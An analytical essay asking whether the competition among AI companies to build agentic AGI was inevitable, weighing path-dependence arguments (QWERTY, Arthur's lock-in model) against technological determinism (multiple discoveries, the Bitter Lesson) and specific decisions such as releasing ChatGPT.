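# Was the race toward agentic AGI inevitable? Technology, belief and path dependence

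## What it means to call the AI race path-dependent

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies to be the first to build artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people now do. As of late 2026, the best-known competitors are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI train models of the same general kind, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and several other companies in China. People in the field call the leading companies "frontier laboratories", though most of them sell products and answer to investors like any other business.

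The money, chips and political backing come from a wider circle. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes an American network of large technology corporations, banks, venture capital firms, research organisations and government agencies, and a parallel effort in China, where the state puts vast resources into AI, partly for military ends. The competition is a race, though one with no agreed finishing line, because the people who run each company consider their rivals when making their largest decisions: how much computing power to buy, how long to test a model and when to release it.

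The goal of the race is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person approving each step. Agentic AGI combines the two. A system could be general without being agentic if it answered legal and medical questions better than professionals do but took no action of its own. It could also be agentic but narrow, like a program that books travel unsupervised and can do nothing else. Some definitions of AGI cover only what a system can do, while others require it to work autonomously, which makes AGI agentic by definition.

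### Four questions in one

"Was the race inevitable?" sounds like a single question, but it contains at least four:

- Would anyone have built agentic AGI, or come as near to it as today's laboratories have?
- If so, when?
- In what form: as autonomous agents or as tools that leave each step to a person, and by which technical method?
- By whom, and under what sort of rivalry?

Evidence that somebody would eventually have built AGI does not show that these particular companies had to race to build it. Someone could believe that cheap computing would sooner or later have led some group to AGI, and also that with other founders it would have come twenty years later, from a public research programme with no close competitor.

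An outcome is contingent if a plausible change to an earlier event or decision would have changed it. It is convergent if many different starting points would have led to much the same outcome. Which term applies can depend on the date chosen as the starting point. A technology might be convergent as seen from 2020, when the chips, methods and investors were already in place, but contingent as seen from 1990. The most sweeping claim of convergence is technological determinism. Jedlička describes its strong form as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and determines social change.

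Path dependence is a kind of contingency in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones, and not only on underlying costs and benefits. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, with the typewriter as their standard example.

### The keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computer keyboards use the QWERTY layout when nothing in a computer's engineering requires it. His answer starts with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built a typewriter with his partners in 1867. Its metal typebars jammed if the typist struck keys in quick succession. They also hit the paper from underneath, out of sight, so the typist might not discover a jam until they lifted the carriage and found a string of repeated letters. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker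 Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics more or less finished the layout.

QWERTY's position was still not secure at the start of the 1880s, when the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Inventors had already found ways to build typewriters without the problematic typebars. Some of these machines had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

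David's explanation is that touch typing had arrived in the meantime, late in the 1880s, and that its teachers adapted it from the start to the Remington keyboard. Three conditions then led manufacturers to adopt QWERTY. First, a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Second, the more offices owned QWERTY machines, the more reason beginners had to learn QWERTY, and the more typists knew it, the more reason offices had to buy QWERTY machines. Third, retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could change the keys on a new model at little expense. The result was lock-in, the state in which switching to an alternative has become too costly, whether or not the alternative is better.

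The case also shows that the four questions can have different answers. If fifty-one people had invented a typewriter before Sholes, the typewriter itself looks convergent, even though the arrangement of its keys, if David is right, was an accident of timing.

### A model with numbers

Arthur (1989) put the same idea into mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, building on a 1983 working paper. In his model, two technologies, A and B, serve the same purpose. People arrive one at a time, choose one, and keep it. Half are type R, who by taste or circumstance do better with A, and half are type S, who do better with B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for the next person.

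| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + earlier adopters of A | 8 + earlier adopters of B |
| Type S | 8 + earlier adopters of A | 10 + earlier adopters of B |

A person who would get the same from both takes the natural favourite. (Arthur's own figures, which Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces, add 1 for every ten adopters; a steeper gain keeps the sums short.)

If A leads by one or two adopters, nobody's choice changes. At a lead of two, a type S person gets exactly as much from either and still chooses B. At a lead of three, the same person gets 1 more from A and chooses it. From then on both types choose A, so every choice widens its lead and B never gains another adopter.

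The order in which people arrive can determine which technology they adopt, as an example with six people shows. If three people of type R arrive first, they all choose A. The fourth person, who is type S, then values A at 8 + 3 = 11 and B at 10, and so chooses A. The last two, also type S, do the same, so all six end up with A. If the order is reversed, all six end up with B. If the types alternate, each technology gets three users and the outcome remains undecided.

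The market stays open for nine adoptions on average. The first adoption gives one technology a lead of one. The next two extend that lead to three, which closes the market, only if both favour the leader, and the chance of that is one in four. Any other pair leaves one of the technologies ahead by one again. Closing the market therefore takes an average of four pairs, plus the first adoption. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix on the subject, treats the process as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, the same mathematics that describes a gambler who plays until he is either ruined or rich. It also follows that whichever technology happens to get the first adopter takes the whole market two times in three.

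The average wait is only nine adoptions because the gain per adopter is large. If each adopter added only 0.1, the decisive lead would be 21 and the average wait 441 adoptions. Early accidents have lasting effects only when adoption makes a technology more attractive. If earlier adopters added nothing, order would not matter, because each type would always take its favourite and the market would settle near an even split. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows that the split is also even when adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when a rush to hydroelectric power uses up the good dam sites.

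So far neither technology is better overall, because type S people gain from B what type R people lose. Now suppose B becomes worth 5 more to everybody after its twentieth adopter, perhaps because engineers have fixed some fault by then. If everyone used B, type S people would be 7 better off than if everyone used A, and type R people would be 3 better off. But the market nearly always settles before B has twenty users, and half the time it settles on A. If A has six adopters and B has three, the next type R person compares 16 with 11, the next type S person compares 14 with 13, and both take A. Each choice is sensible for the person who makes it, but together these choices keep B from reaching its twentieth adopter, so nobody gets the extra 5.

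A sponsor can still rescue B by paying new adopters enough to choose it, but the cost rises quickly as A gains adopters. When A has six adopters and B has three, winning the next six for B would cost about 15 units if all were type R, and much less if some were type S. B would then lead by three and need no further subsidy. If the sponsor waits until A has fifty adopters, winning over type R adopters in the same way costs more than 1,000 units. Arthur concluded that small government subsidies will not revive the excluded technology, while large ones will drive out the dominant one.

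The people in this model look only at past adoptions. Real buyers also guess what others will do, and both economists saw that this can make matters worse. David wrote that a system could beat its rivals merely because its purchasers expected it to. Such a belief is self-fulfilling, because people who act on it help make it true.

### Was anything lost?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis spent the 1990s disputing all this, beginning with the facts. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they went back to the old typing experiments and the early typewriter trade and concluded that QWERTY is about as good a design as any other. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days. They had great trouble finding the Navy's report, as they recount in *Typing Errors* (Reason,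 1996), and the study turned out to be poor. It compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 retrained on QWERTY, but calculated the two groups' speeds by different rules, which put QWERTY at a disadvantage. By one account, August Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists practising four hours a day needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY.

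This is strong evidence that nobody is wasting a fortune by typing on QWERTY, but weaker evidence that the best keyboard won. Puffert, an economic historian closer to David's side, accepts that switching would cost more than it brought, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation, which is that outsiders offered typing lessons for QWERTY first. He also cites an ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives; the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put the gap at 2 to 6 per cent at most. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that the layout was close to the best solution its designers could have managed in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem.

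The theoretical half of the objection matters more for the AI race. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argued five years later that models like Arthur's leave out people who can see ahead and profit from it. In the example above, anyone who owned technology B and knew about the extra 5 would spend 15 units on early adopters and recover the money from later ones. The better technology loses only if somebody knows it is better and nobody manages to profit from that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis think this combination is rare. Laboratory evidence supports their view. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whom Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes, ran market experiments in 2009 and found no case of people staying with an inferior product. This evidence counts for less than the historical cases, though, because a laboratory can't reproduce decades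 of accumulated training and machinery.

Liebowitz and Margolis also complained that writers on path dependence conflate claims of very different strength, and they distinguished three degrees. The numbers above are consistent with all three.

First-degree path dependence involves no loss. Without the extra 5, chance picks A or B, the choice lasts, and people are on the whole as well off as they would have been with the other option.

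Second-degree path dependence involves a loss, here the extra 5, that nobody could have foreseen while the market was still open. People may regret the outcome later, but they made no error given what they knew.

Third-degree path dependence involves a loss that people knew about and could have avoided. Someone knew of the extra 5, and a workable arrangement would have secured it for less than it was worth, but no one made that arrangement. Liebowitz and Margolis counted only this kind as a market failure, and they doubted that anyone had documented a real case.

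Much depends on the word "workable". They count the cost of getting everyone to agree like any other cost, so if agreement would cost more than it gained, there is nothing to remedy. Puffert tests this on Britain's small coal wagons, which stayed in use until after the Second World War, although research by the historian Peter Scott suggests that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. Much of the fleet belonged to the collieries, the law protected the owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The wagons were replaced after the state nationalised both industries. Whether the loss was avoidable before then depends on whether changing the law would have cost more than it gained, which Scott did not work out. A large and visible loss can apparently persist for decades without counting as one that could have been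 remedied.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, considered the test biased. He objected that the argument that someone would already have fixed a big enough loss assumes what it is meant to prove, that markets work. He also saw no reason why the whole burden of proof should fall on those who doubt it. He asked for less to establish path dependence itself. A historian must show that several courses were feasible at some branch point, and that each was stable enough that people would not soon have drifted back to a common one. The historian must also show that nobody chose the actual course for the consequences that interest us now.

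A critic of the AI race needs different evidence for different claims. To establish that the race is path-dependent, the critic needs only first-degree evidence that another order of events, such as different founders or an early bet on different chips, would have led to a different, lasting outcome. This does not imply that anyone was at fault. The second-degree claim is that the outcome is also worse than some alternative, and the laboratories can fairly answer that no one could have known. A critic who calls the race a mistake that people should have avoided is making a third-degree claim. That critic must show that there was a better course, that people in a position to act knew at the time that it was better, and that rival companies, and perhaps rival states, could actually have reached an arrangement to follow it.

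The last of these will be the hardest to show, but the critic has one advantage over those who argue for the Dvorak keyboard. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is a sponsor who pays early adopters and collects later, as the owner of a keyboard or video format can. If the better course for AI is a slower or safer one, most of the benefit goes to the public at large, and no company can charge the public for it. The lack of a private sponsor is therefore poor evidence that no better course existed. Governments, or the companies acting together, may also have been unable to change course, and in that case Liebowitz and Margolis would class even a grave loss as second-degree. But a loss that nobody could have foreseen when the laboratories began becomes avoidable, and so third-degree, as soon as people see it and have a workable way to change course.

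## The case that technology and economics fixed the course

Determinists think the AI race could not have taken a lastingly different course. On their view, other founders or an early bet on other chips would have changed some names and dates, but every route would still have ended in autonomous AI. Critics who call the race path-dependent have to find a point at which it could have gone another way and stayed there. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state the determinist view about as strongly as anyone has in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the future, and that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they decide now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it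 from reaching the valley floor.

The three run Mechanize, a company that works toward automating the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Drago sees the whole argument as a recruiting device, since engineers will join more readily if they believe the work will happen with or without them. He also has a stake, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist people. The argument should be judged regardless of either company's interests.

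It has four premises:

- Every invention depends on earlier ones, which limits the order in which technologies can appear.
- Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
- Societies that have had no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies.
- If a technology brings large, quick advantages and has no good substitute, efforts to block it only delay it.

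Barnett and colleagues add that AI is such a technology, and that AI which replaces workers will outcompete AI which assists them. They are therefore confident that someone would build autonomous AI and that it would replace workers, and they think it hardly matters who builds it. They leave the date open because they accept that people can hasten or delay the result. This answers one of Drago's complaints, that believers in inevitability shouldn't need to work so hard for it, because people can consistently try to speed up something they think would happen anyway.

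The comparison with a stream assumes there is only one valley. Arthur's model has two, and early accidents determine which one is reached. The case that technology and economics fixed the course needs premises that rule out a second valley.

### What has to come first

Few people dispute that inventions depend on earlier ones. In Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his map of more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 links between them, drawn mostly from Wikipedia. Every link runs from an earlier technology to a later one, which makes the map a directed acyclic graph. Weather forecasting, for example, depended on the telegraph, because before it, news of the weather travelled more slowly than the weather itself.

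A graph like this rules out some orders of invention but allows many others. Drago points out that the dependencies do not force people to develop tools for cyberattack before tools for cyberdefence. Having the prerequisites also does not mean that people will use them promptly. Hourglasses require blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, when Europe already had mechanical clocks. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies did not reinvent it until 1962. The determinist therefore needs evidence that such gaps are unusual.

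### Inventions made more than once

That evidence is supposed to come from cases in which several people had the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. In 1876 Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing a telephone on the same day that Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on one. Barnett and colleagues argue that GPT-4 fits this pattern because it appeared within about two years after the computing power it required became available.

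Sociologists call these cases "multiples" and have collected them for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list in 1922 which, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, contained 148 inventions. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the 1961 claim by Robert Merton, who later gathered 264 cases, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer. He thought many of these would have become multiples if other researchers had not stopped when they heard of the discovery. According to Brooke, a historian of science, Merton took scientists' anxiety about being first as a sign that they know how close the others are. Merton also had something like a natural experiment in Henry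 Cavendish, because many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown when he died and other scientists made them again.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) described a scientific genius as the equivalent of a considerable number of less talented scientists, who between them would eventually have made the same discoveries. On that view, losing an exceptional person delays discoveries but does not prevent them.

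The evidence from multiples has a serious selection problem, because a list of multiples contains only inventions that somebody made. Inventions that became possible but that nobody made would count against determinism, and historians can't find those by searching the record of inventions. Merton recognized this difficulty. He wrote that we know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed, so discoveries are "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody had yet identified very well.

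The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to estimate the missing cases. Suppose many people could each make a certain discovery, each with a small chance of doing so, and they work independently. The number who succeed then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If on average *m* people make a discovery of this kind, the chance that nobody makes it is e⁻ᵐ and the chance that exactly one person does is m × e⁻ᵐ. Some illustrative values:

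| Average number of discoverers | Nobody | One person | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

In the first row, people miss 37 per cent of the discoveries they could have made. A historian sees only the other 63 per cent, and 42 per cent of those (26 out of 63) are multiples, which would look like good evidence of inevitability.

Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, the collected summaries of his papers, that the Poisson formula predicted almost all the variation in two lists of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person), one by Merton and the other by Ogburn and Thomas. In 1978 he inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail entirely, and that scientific and technical progress is largely indeterminate. The next year he compared three explanations of multiples, using 579 of them and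 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius. A later book by Simonton still gave chance the primary role.

But the same table also supports the determinist. The average in the first column rises with the number of people who work on a problem and the time they have. If that average triples, the chance that everyone misses the discovery falls from 37 to 5 per cent. Merton had argued the converse, that a discovery that seemed certain may not come for a long time if only one or two groups get grants.

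The largest recent test reached a more determinist conclusion than Simonton's. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched some 40 million journal articles using a "disruption index", which compares how often later papers cite a paper alone and how often they cite it together with the older work it built on. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 30 cite only the older work, the index is (60 − 10) / 100, or 0.5. They took 12,564 much-cited papers that scored above 0.2 and counted as multiples those that had displaced the same predecessor. The counts did not fit a Poisson distribution, because a few discoveries had far more discoverers than that distribution predicts. Contrary to Simonton, Li, Lin and Wu say that Merton's cases do not fit one either.

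Li and colleagues still think Merton was right that breakthroughs are inevitable. Their data can't establish this, since they too began with papers that somebody had written. Two papers that displace the same predecessor aren't necessarily independent, either. One of their examples pairs Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA with one by Franklin and Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows two technical faults in the index. One missing citation can move it from its lowest value to its highest, and it can miss a simultaneous discovery altogether when one of the papers cites the other.

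### How often would someone else have done it?

A better method is to start with all the work in a field and measure the share that somebody duplicated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this, and the shares are small. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies about 2.5 per cent over a project's whole life. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, two or more teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases.

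Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the patent office held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications. Even if every one was a case of independent invention, they would equal only 0.02 per cent of the successful applications.

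Clancy then applies such rates to an idea that its discoverer had dropped. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰). The claim that things are invented soon after they become possible is therefore probably false for a typical paper or patent.

The determinist doesn't need rediscovery to be likely for typical papers, and Clancy's own evidence on important ones is the best support for the position. Researchers concentrate on problems that look valuable. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody has rediscovered it after twenty years is 12 per cent. If a few problems draw most of the effort, one would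 expect the long tail that Li and colleagues found.

Clancy makes an exception for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people work on them, so if one researcher gives up, decades may pass before another takes over. How well the determinist argument fits AI therefore depends on the date. Once investors and governments could see that large models were valuable, many groups had reason to build them. It is much less clear that many did when AGI still looked like a fringe ambition.

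### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues argue that separate societies converge, citing the meeting of Spaniards and Aztecs in 1519. Their ancestors had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Kevin Kelly claims more broadly in *Progression of the Inevitable* that early technologies on different continents appeared in a set order.

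Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts, although the Maya had paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push carts and barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. His evidence on Mesoamerica comes from a blog, and he doesn't consider whether handcarts would have been useful on steep or unpaved ground. Still, the case shows that societies on both sides of the Atlantic could arrive at the same invention and use it differently. A determinist about AI needs societies to converge on both the invention and its use, because a race requires people to put resources into an idea as well as think of it.

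The comparison also has the selection problem. Aztec Mexico and Spain were both large agricultural states, and a list of what they shared leaves out anything that only one of them had. Drago notes that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states. There are also few fully separate cases in history to count.

Modern science provides better ones, which Clancy also reviews. The First World War cut German and Allied scientists off from each other's journals, and the share of citations to work from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of their papers suggest that the two groups' topics drifted further apart with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole areas that Americans had barely touched. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, was stuck on one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the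 answer before he learned that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such questions. Yet it is far from clear that the quality of American mathematics changed much once the two sides could talk freely. Perhaps both had already found the most important results, or perhaps those results had crossed the border anyway. Nobody has shown that isolated communities differ in essentials, though they clearly diverge in detail within a few years.

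### The Bitter Lesson

None of this is specific to AI. The best-known argument that is specific to AI comes from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial, error and reward). In his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton describes a pattern that recurs across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress stalls. Eventually a more general method overtakes theirs by using far more computation, usually for search (trying out many possibilities) or for learning from data.

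Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players know. Some twenty years later, search combined with learning succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton attributes this pattern to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Methods that can use more computation therefore keep improving, while human insight into a given problem grows slowly.

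If Sutton is right, general methods win whichever approach the field begins with, because cheap computation from outside the field favours them, and researchers who start with hand-written rules will eventually switch. The determinist can point to this outside influence, which was missing in the story of the keyboard, where another layout with the same head start could have won.

However, the lesson explains less of the AI race than it may seem to. Search and learning are broad categories that include chess programs, protein-folding models and chatbots. One can accept everything Sutton says without expecting language models, autonomous agents or a few companies spending billions to be first. His examples also come from fields with clear measures of success, such as games won or words recognised, where a better method is obvious.

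### What would prove it wrong?

The claim that people can't stop a technology that has no substitutes rests on another set of historical cases. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press with licences and censorship but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers got the designs out. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power was easier to restrict because people could burn coal or gas instead.

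In all three failures the technology already existed and was fairly easy to copy, so the failures are evidence more about stopping a technology's spread than about stopping its invention. Drago adds that substitutes partly result from policy. Renewable energy, for example, couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it through years of losses.

He also objects that the thesis is unfalsifiable, and this is a real weakness. If people could have built a technology but didn't, a determinist can say that its time will come, as it eventually did for wheeled traffic in Mexico City, or that it never offered a decisive advantage. A determinist can dismiss the hourglass's delay of more than a thousand years, for example, by pointing out that people had water clocks. If any delay is acceptable, and the only sign of a decisive advantage is that people built the technology,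 then no history could count against the theory.

The best reply is to settle the questions of importance and time beforehand. Importance can be judged this way, since the protein researchers Clancy cites predicted each protein's value using only facts available before work on it began, and the promising proteins did attract more teams. On time, Barnett and colleagues explain the absence of human cloning by arguing that its benefits would take many decades to arrive and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They can't make the same argument about AI, because they expect it to bring large advantages quickly.

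The determinist position then becomes testable. It would be false if several rival countries had the chips, methods and money to build autonomous AI, but for a generation all of them built only tools that assist people, or held back entirely. It would also be false if one country held back for that long while its rivals went ahead, and did not fall behind them economically or militarily. Both tests take decades, so for now the determinist case depends on how well the record of other technologies applies to autonomous AI.

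## The case that beliefs and particular decisions made the race

Other people accept that AGI is feasible and that cheap computing made a race possible, but think that starting one also took particular people with unusual beliefs and a few decisions that could have gone the other way.

In 2025, a commenter on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimated that the race toward agentic AGI is much closer to 50 per cent "cultural/path-dependent" than to 5 per cent. The "intelligence curse" is the worry that most people will lose their power once their labour is no longer valuable. Greenblatt doubted that tools to make people more productive would help much, and the commenter replied that this depends partly on how contingent technical progress is. The commenter mentions having written about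 the intelligence curse with Luke Drago, so he is almost certainly Rudolf Laine, who posts as L Rudolf L.

His reason is that the big laboratories base their decisions on particular beliefs about AGI and when it will arrive. He thinks these beliefs are probably true, at least in their general direction, but he doubts that the industry would have been so "situationally aware", or alert to how close AGI might be, in other versions of history. In *The Intelligence Curse*, L Rudolf L (2025) had already described how such a belief feeds a race, with the expectation of imminent AGI pushing many people into projects that would automate all work. Without that expectation, companies might still have sold translation and writing software built on language models, but they would have had less reason to bet billions on reaching AGI first.

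Another commenter disagreed, and gave three reasons for thinking the race much less path-dependent. The first was the enormous growth in the computation used for AI. The second was the bitter lesson, Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation keep outperforming others. The third was that pure self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, has begun to bring smaller gains. The commenter didn't explain why the smaller gains matter, but perhaps meant that any developer facing them would turn to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to achieve goals and so brings it closer to being an agent.

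The growth of computation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes partly from cheaper chips and partly from higher spending on them. If chips became 10 times cheaper and spending rose a hundredfold, computation would grow a thousandfold, but only the factor of 10 would be there whatever anyone believed about AGI. Much of the spending may come from the beliefs Laine has in mind, and if so, it isn't evidence that those beliefs made little difference.

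However, Laine weakens his own argument when he says that the beliefs are probably true. If AGI is close, the evidence should become clearer as models improve, and more people should come to accept it regardless of who founded the first laboratories. The early believers would then have affected only when the industry noticed.

### What "50 per cent" could mean

Laine offered his figure of 50 per cent as an impression, and it could mean at least two things. It could mean that if we reran history a hundred times from 2010, with small differences in who met whom and who funded what, a race toward agentic AGI would be under way by 2026 in fifty of the reruns. Or it could mean that beliefs account for half of what caused the race in our actual history, with technology and economics accounting for the rest.

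Suppose a race toward AGI starts once AI developers have raised 100 units of investment. If history were rerun many times, ordinary commercial demand would supply part of this every time. People who believe that AGI is near would supply the rest, but only in the reruns where they found each other and organised in time. The race would therefore start only in those reruns.

| | From commercial demand | From believers | Reruns in which believers organise | Reruns with a race |
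|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few believers needed | 95 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Many believers needed | 50 | 50 | 95 | 95 |

When the race needs only a few believers, they contribute a twentieth of the money, yet half of the reruns have no race because those believers are missing. When it needs many, they contribute half of the money, but the race is nearly certain because almost any history produces enough of them. One person could correctly call this second race half cultural, based on who funds it, and another could correctly call it 95 per cent inevitable, based on how often it happens.

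That case also shows why "cultural" and "path-dependent" should not be treated as the same thing. The race is cultural because it depends on a belief, but it is hardly path-dependent, because nearly every order of events leads to that belief.

Assigning shares of the cause is harder to defend than counting reruns. In both rows of the table, the race needs both the commercial money and the believers' money, so removing either prevents it. A 95–5 split of the investment doesn't imply a 95–5 split of the responsibility, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Counting reruns at least gives a definite answer in principle, although nobody can do the experiment.

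That answer still depends on the deadline. Suppose that from 2010 on, a race has the same chance of starting each year until one does, and that half of a hundred reruns have one by 2026. Then 75 of them have one by 2042, and 95 by about 2079. Laine's 50 per cent and the 5 per cent he rejects could both describe the same hundred reruns, with deadlines about 50 years apart. The real gap would probably be shorter, since cheaper computation should make a race more likely each year.

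### Three decisions

Laine does not say which events might have gone differently. Drago does. He names three decisions:

- Google published its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.
- Wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit (documents from its founding show more of what they had in mind).
- OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

Drago argues that the profit motive alone explains none of these decisions well. Google gave away a valuable design. OpenAI's donors, by his account, put up a billion dollars without expecting a return. Most people inside OpenAI did not think ChatGPT would succeed, yet its release led to the investment boom.

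Three such decisions would be enough to produce Laine's number. If each had an 80 per cent chance of going as it did, and a race by 2026 needed all three, the race would appear in 51 reruns out of 100 (0.8³). This assumes that nothing else could have had the same effect. If there was an even chance in each case that another company or donor would have filled the gap, each probability rises to 90 per cent and the race appears in 73 reruns (0.9³). The argument therefore depends on how replaceable each decision was.

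These decisions were probably not equally replaceable, and they affected different things. If Google had kept the transformer secret, it would still have had the technology, but it might have had fewer competitors. Without its donors, OpenAI would not have been competing, at least not so early. Without ChatGPT, investors might have taken longer to notice how much the public wanted such a product, though other companies were also working on chatbots.

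Drago concludes that AGI is now decades closer than it would have been without the three decisions, citing a tenfold drop since 2020 in experts' estimates of the time left. This is weak evidence, because an expert's estimate could have fallen from fifty years to five even if the expected date of AGI had never moved and the earlier guess was simply bad. To show that the decisions moved the date, Drago would need an estimate of what everyone else would have done without them.

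Drago's argument only partly meets David's conditions for path dependence. He shows convincingly that several courses were feasible, because Google could have withheld its paper and the donors could have given their money to something else. It is less clear that nobody chose the actual course for the consequences it has today. The release of ChatGPT meets this condition if OpenAI's staff expected little from it, but OpenAI's founders already had AGI in mind. The gap in his argument is that he offers little evidence that another course would have lasted. He argues mainly that the three decisions made AGI come sooner, which Barnett and colleagues can accept.

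His best example of a stable alternative is the Moon race. He argues that the Apollo programme put people on the Moon generations earlier than ordinary economic incentives would have, because the United States and the Soviet Union both saw their conflict as existential. The example is stronger than he makes it, because after the last Apollo landing in 1972 nobody landed on the Moon again for at least half a century, although people knew how. Without that rivalry, a world in which no one had walked on the Moon might have lasted a very long time.

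Drago says that Barnett and colleagues set Apollo aside because they consider it useless. He objects that it gave makers of integrated circuits a stable early market. But usefulness is still relevant to the comparison, because nobody could recover the cost of a Moon landing by selling seats, while a company can sell useful AI systems long before it reaches AGI. Apollo is therefore a better comparison for the years when OpenAI relied on donations than for the years after ChatGPT, when investors could see a product that people wanted.

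### How much one person can change

A few decisions could have made the race only if a few people have far more influence than everyone else, as they seem to in AI. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly added another five hundred million. A company wouldn't offer that much if it could easily hire someone just as good. Still, the offer reflects what the researcher is worth to Meta in competition with its rivals. A few months' lead might justify it even if another laboratory would have made the same advances soon afterwards.

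Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when the early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles on 26 September 1983, is a more dramatic case. He correctly judged it a false alarm. This may have prevented a nuclear war, although his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. But Petrov affected whether people used nuclear weapons when two countries already had thousands of them. His case is a reason to care who runs an AI laboratory in a crisis, but we can learn less from it about whether the laboratories would exist.

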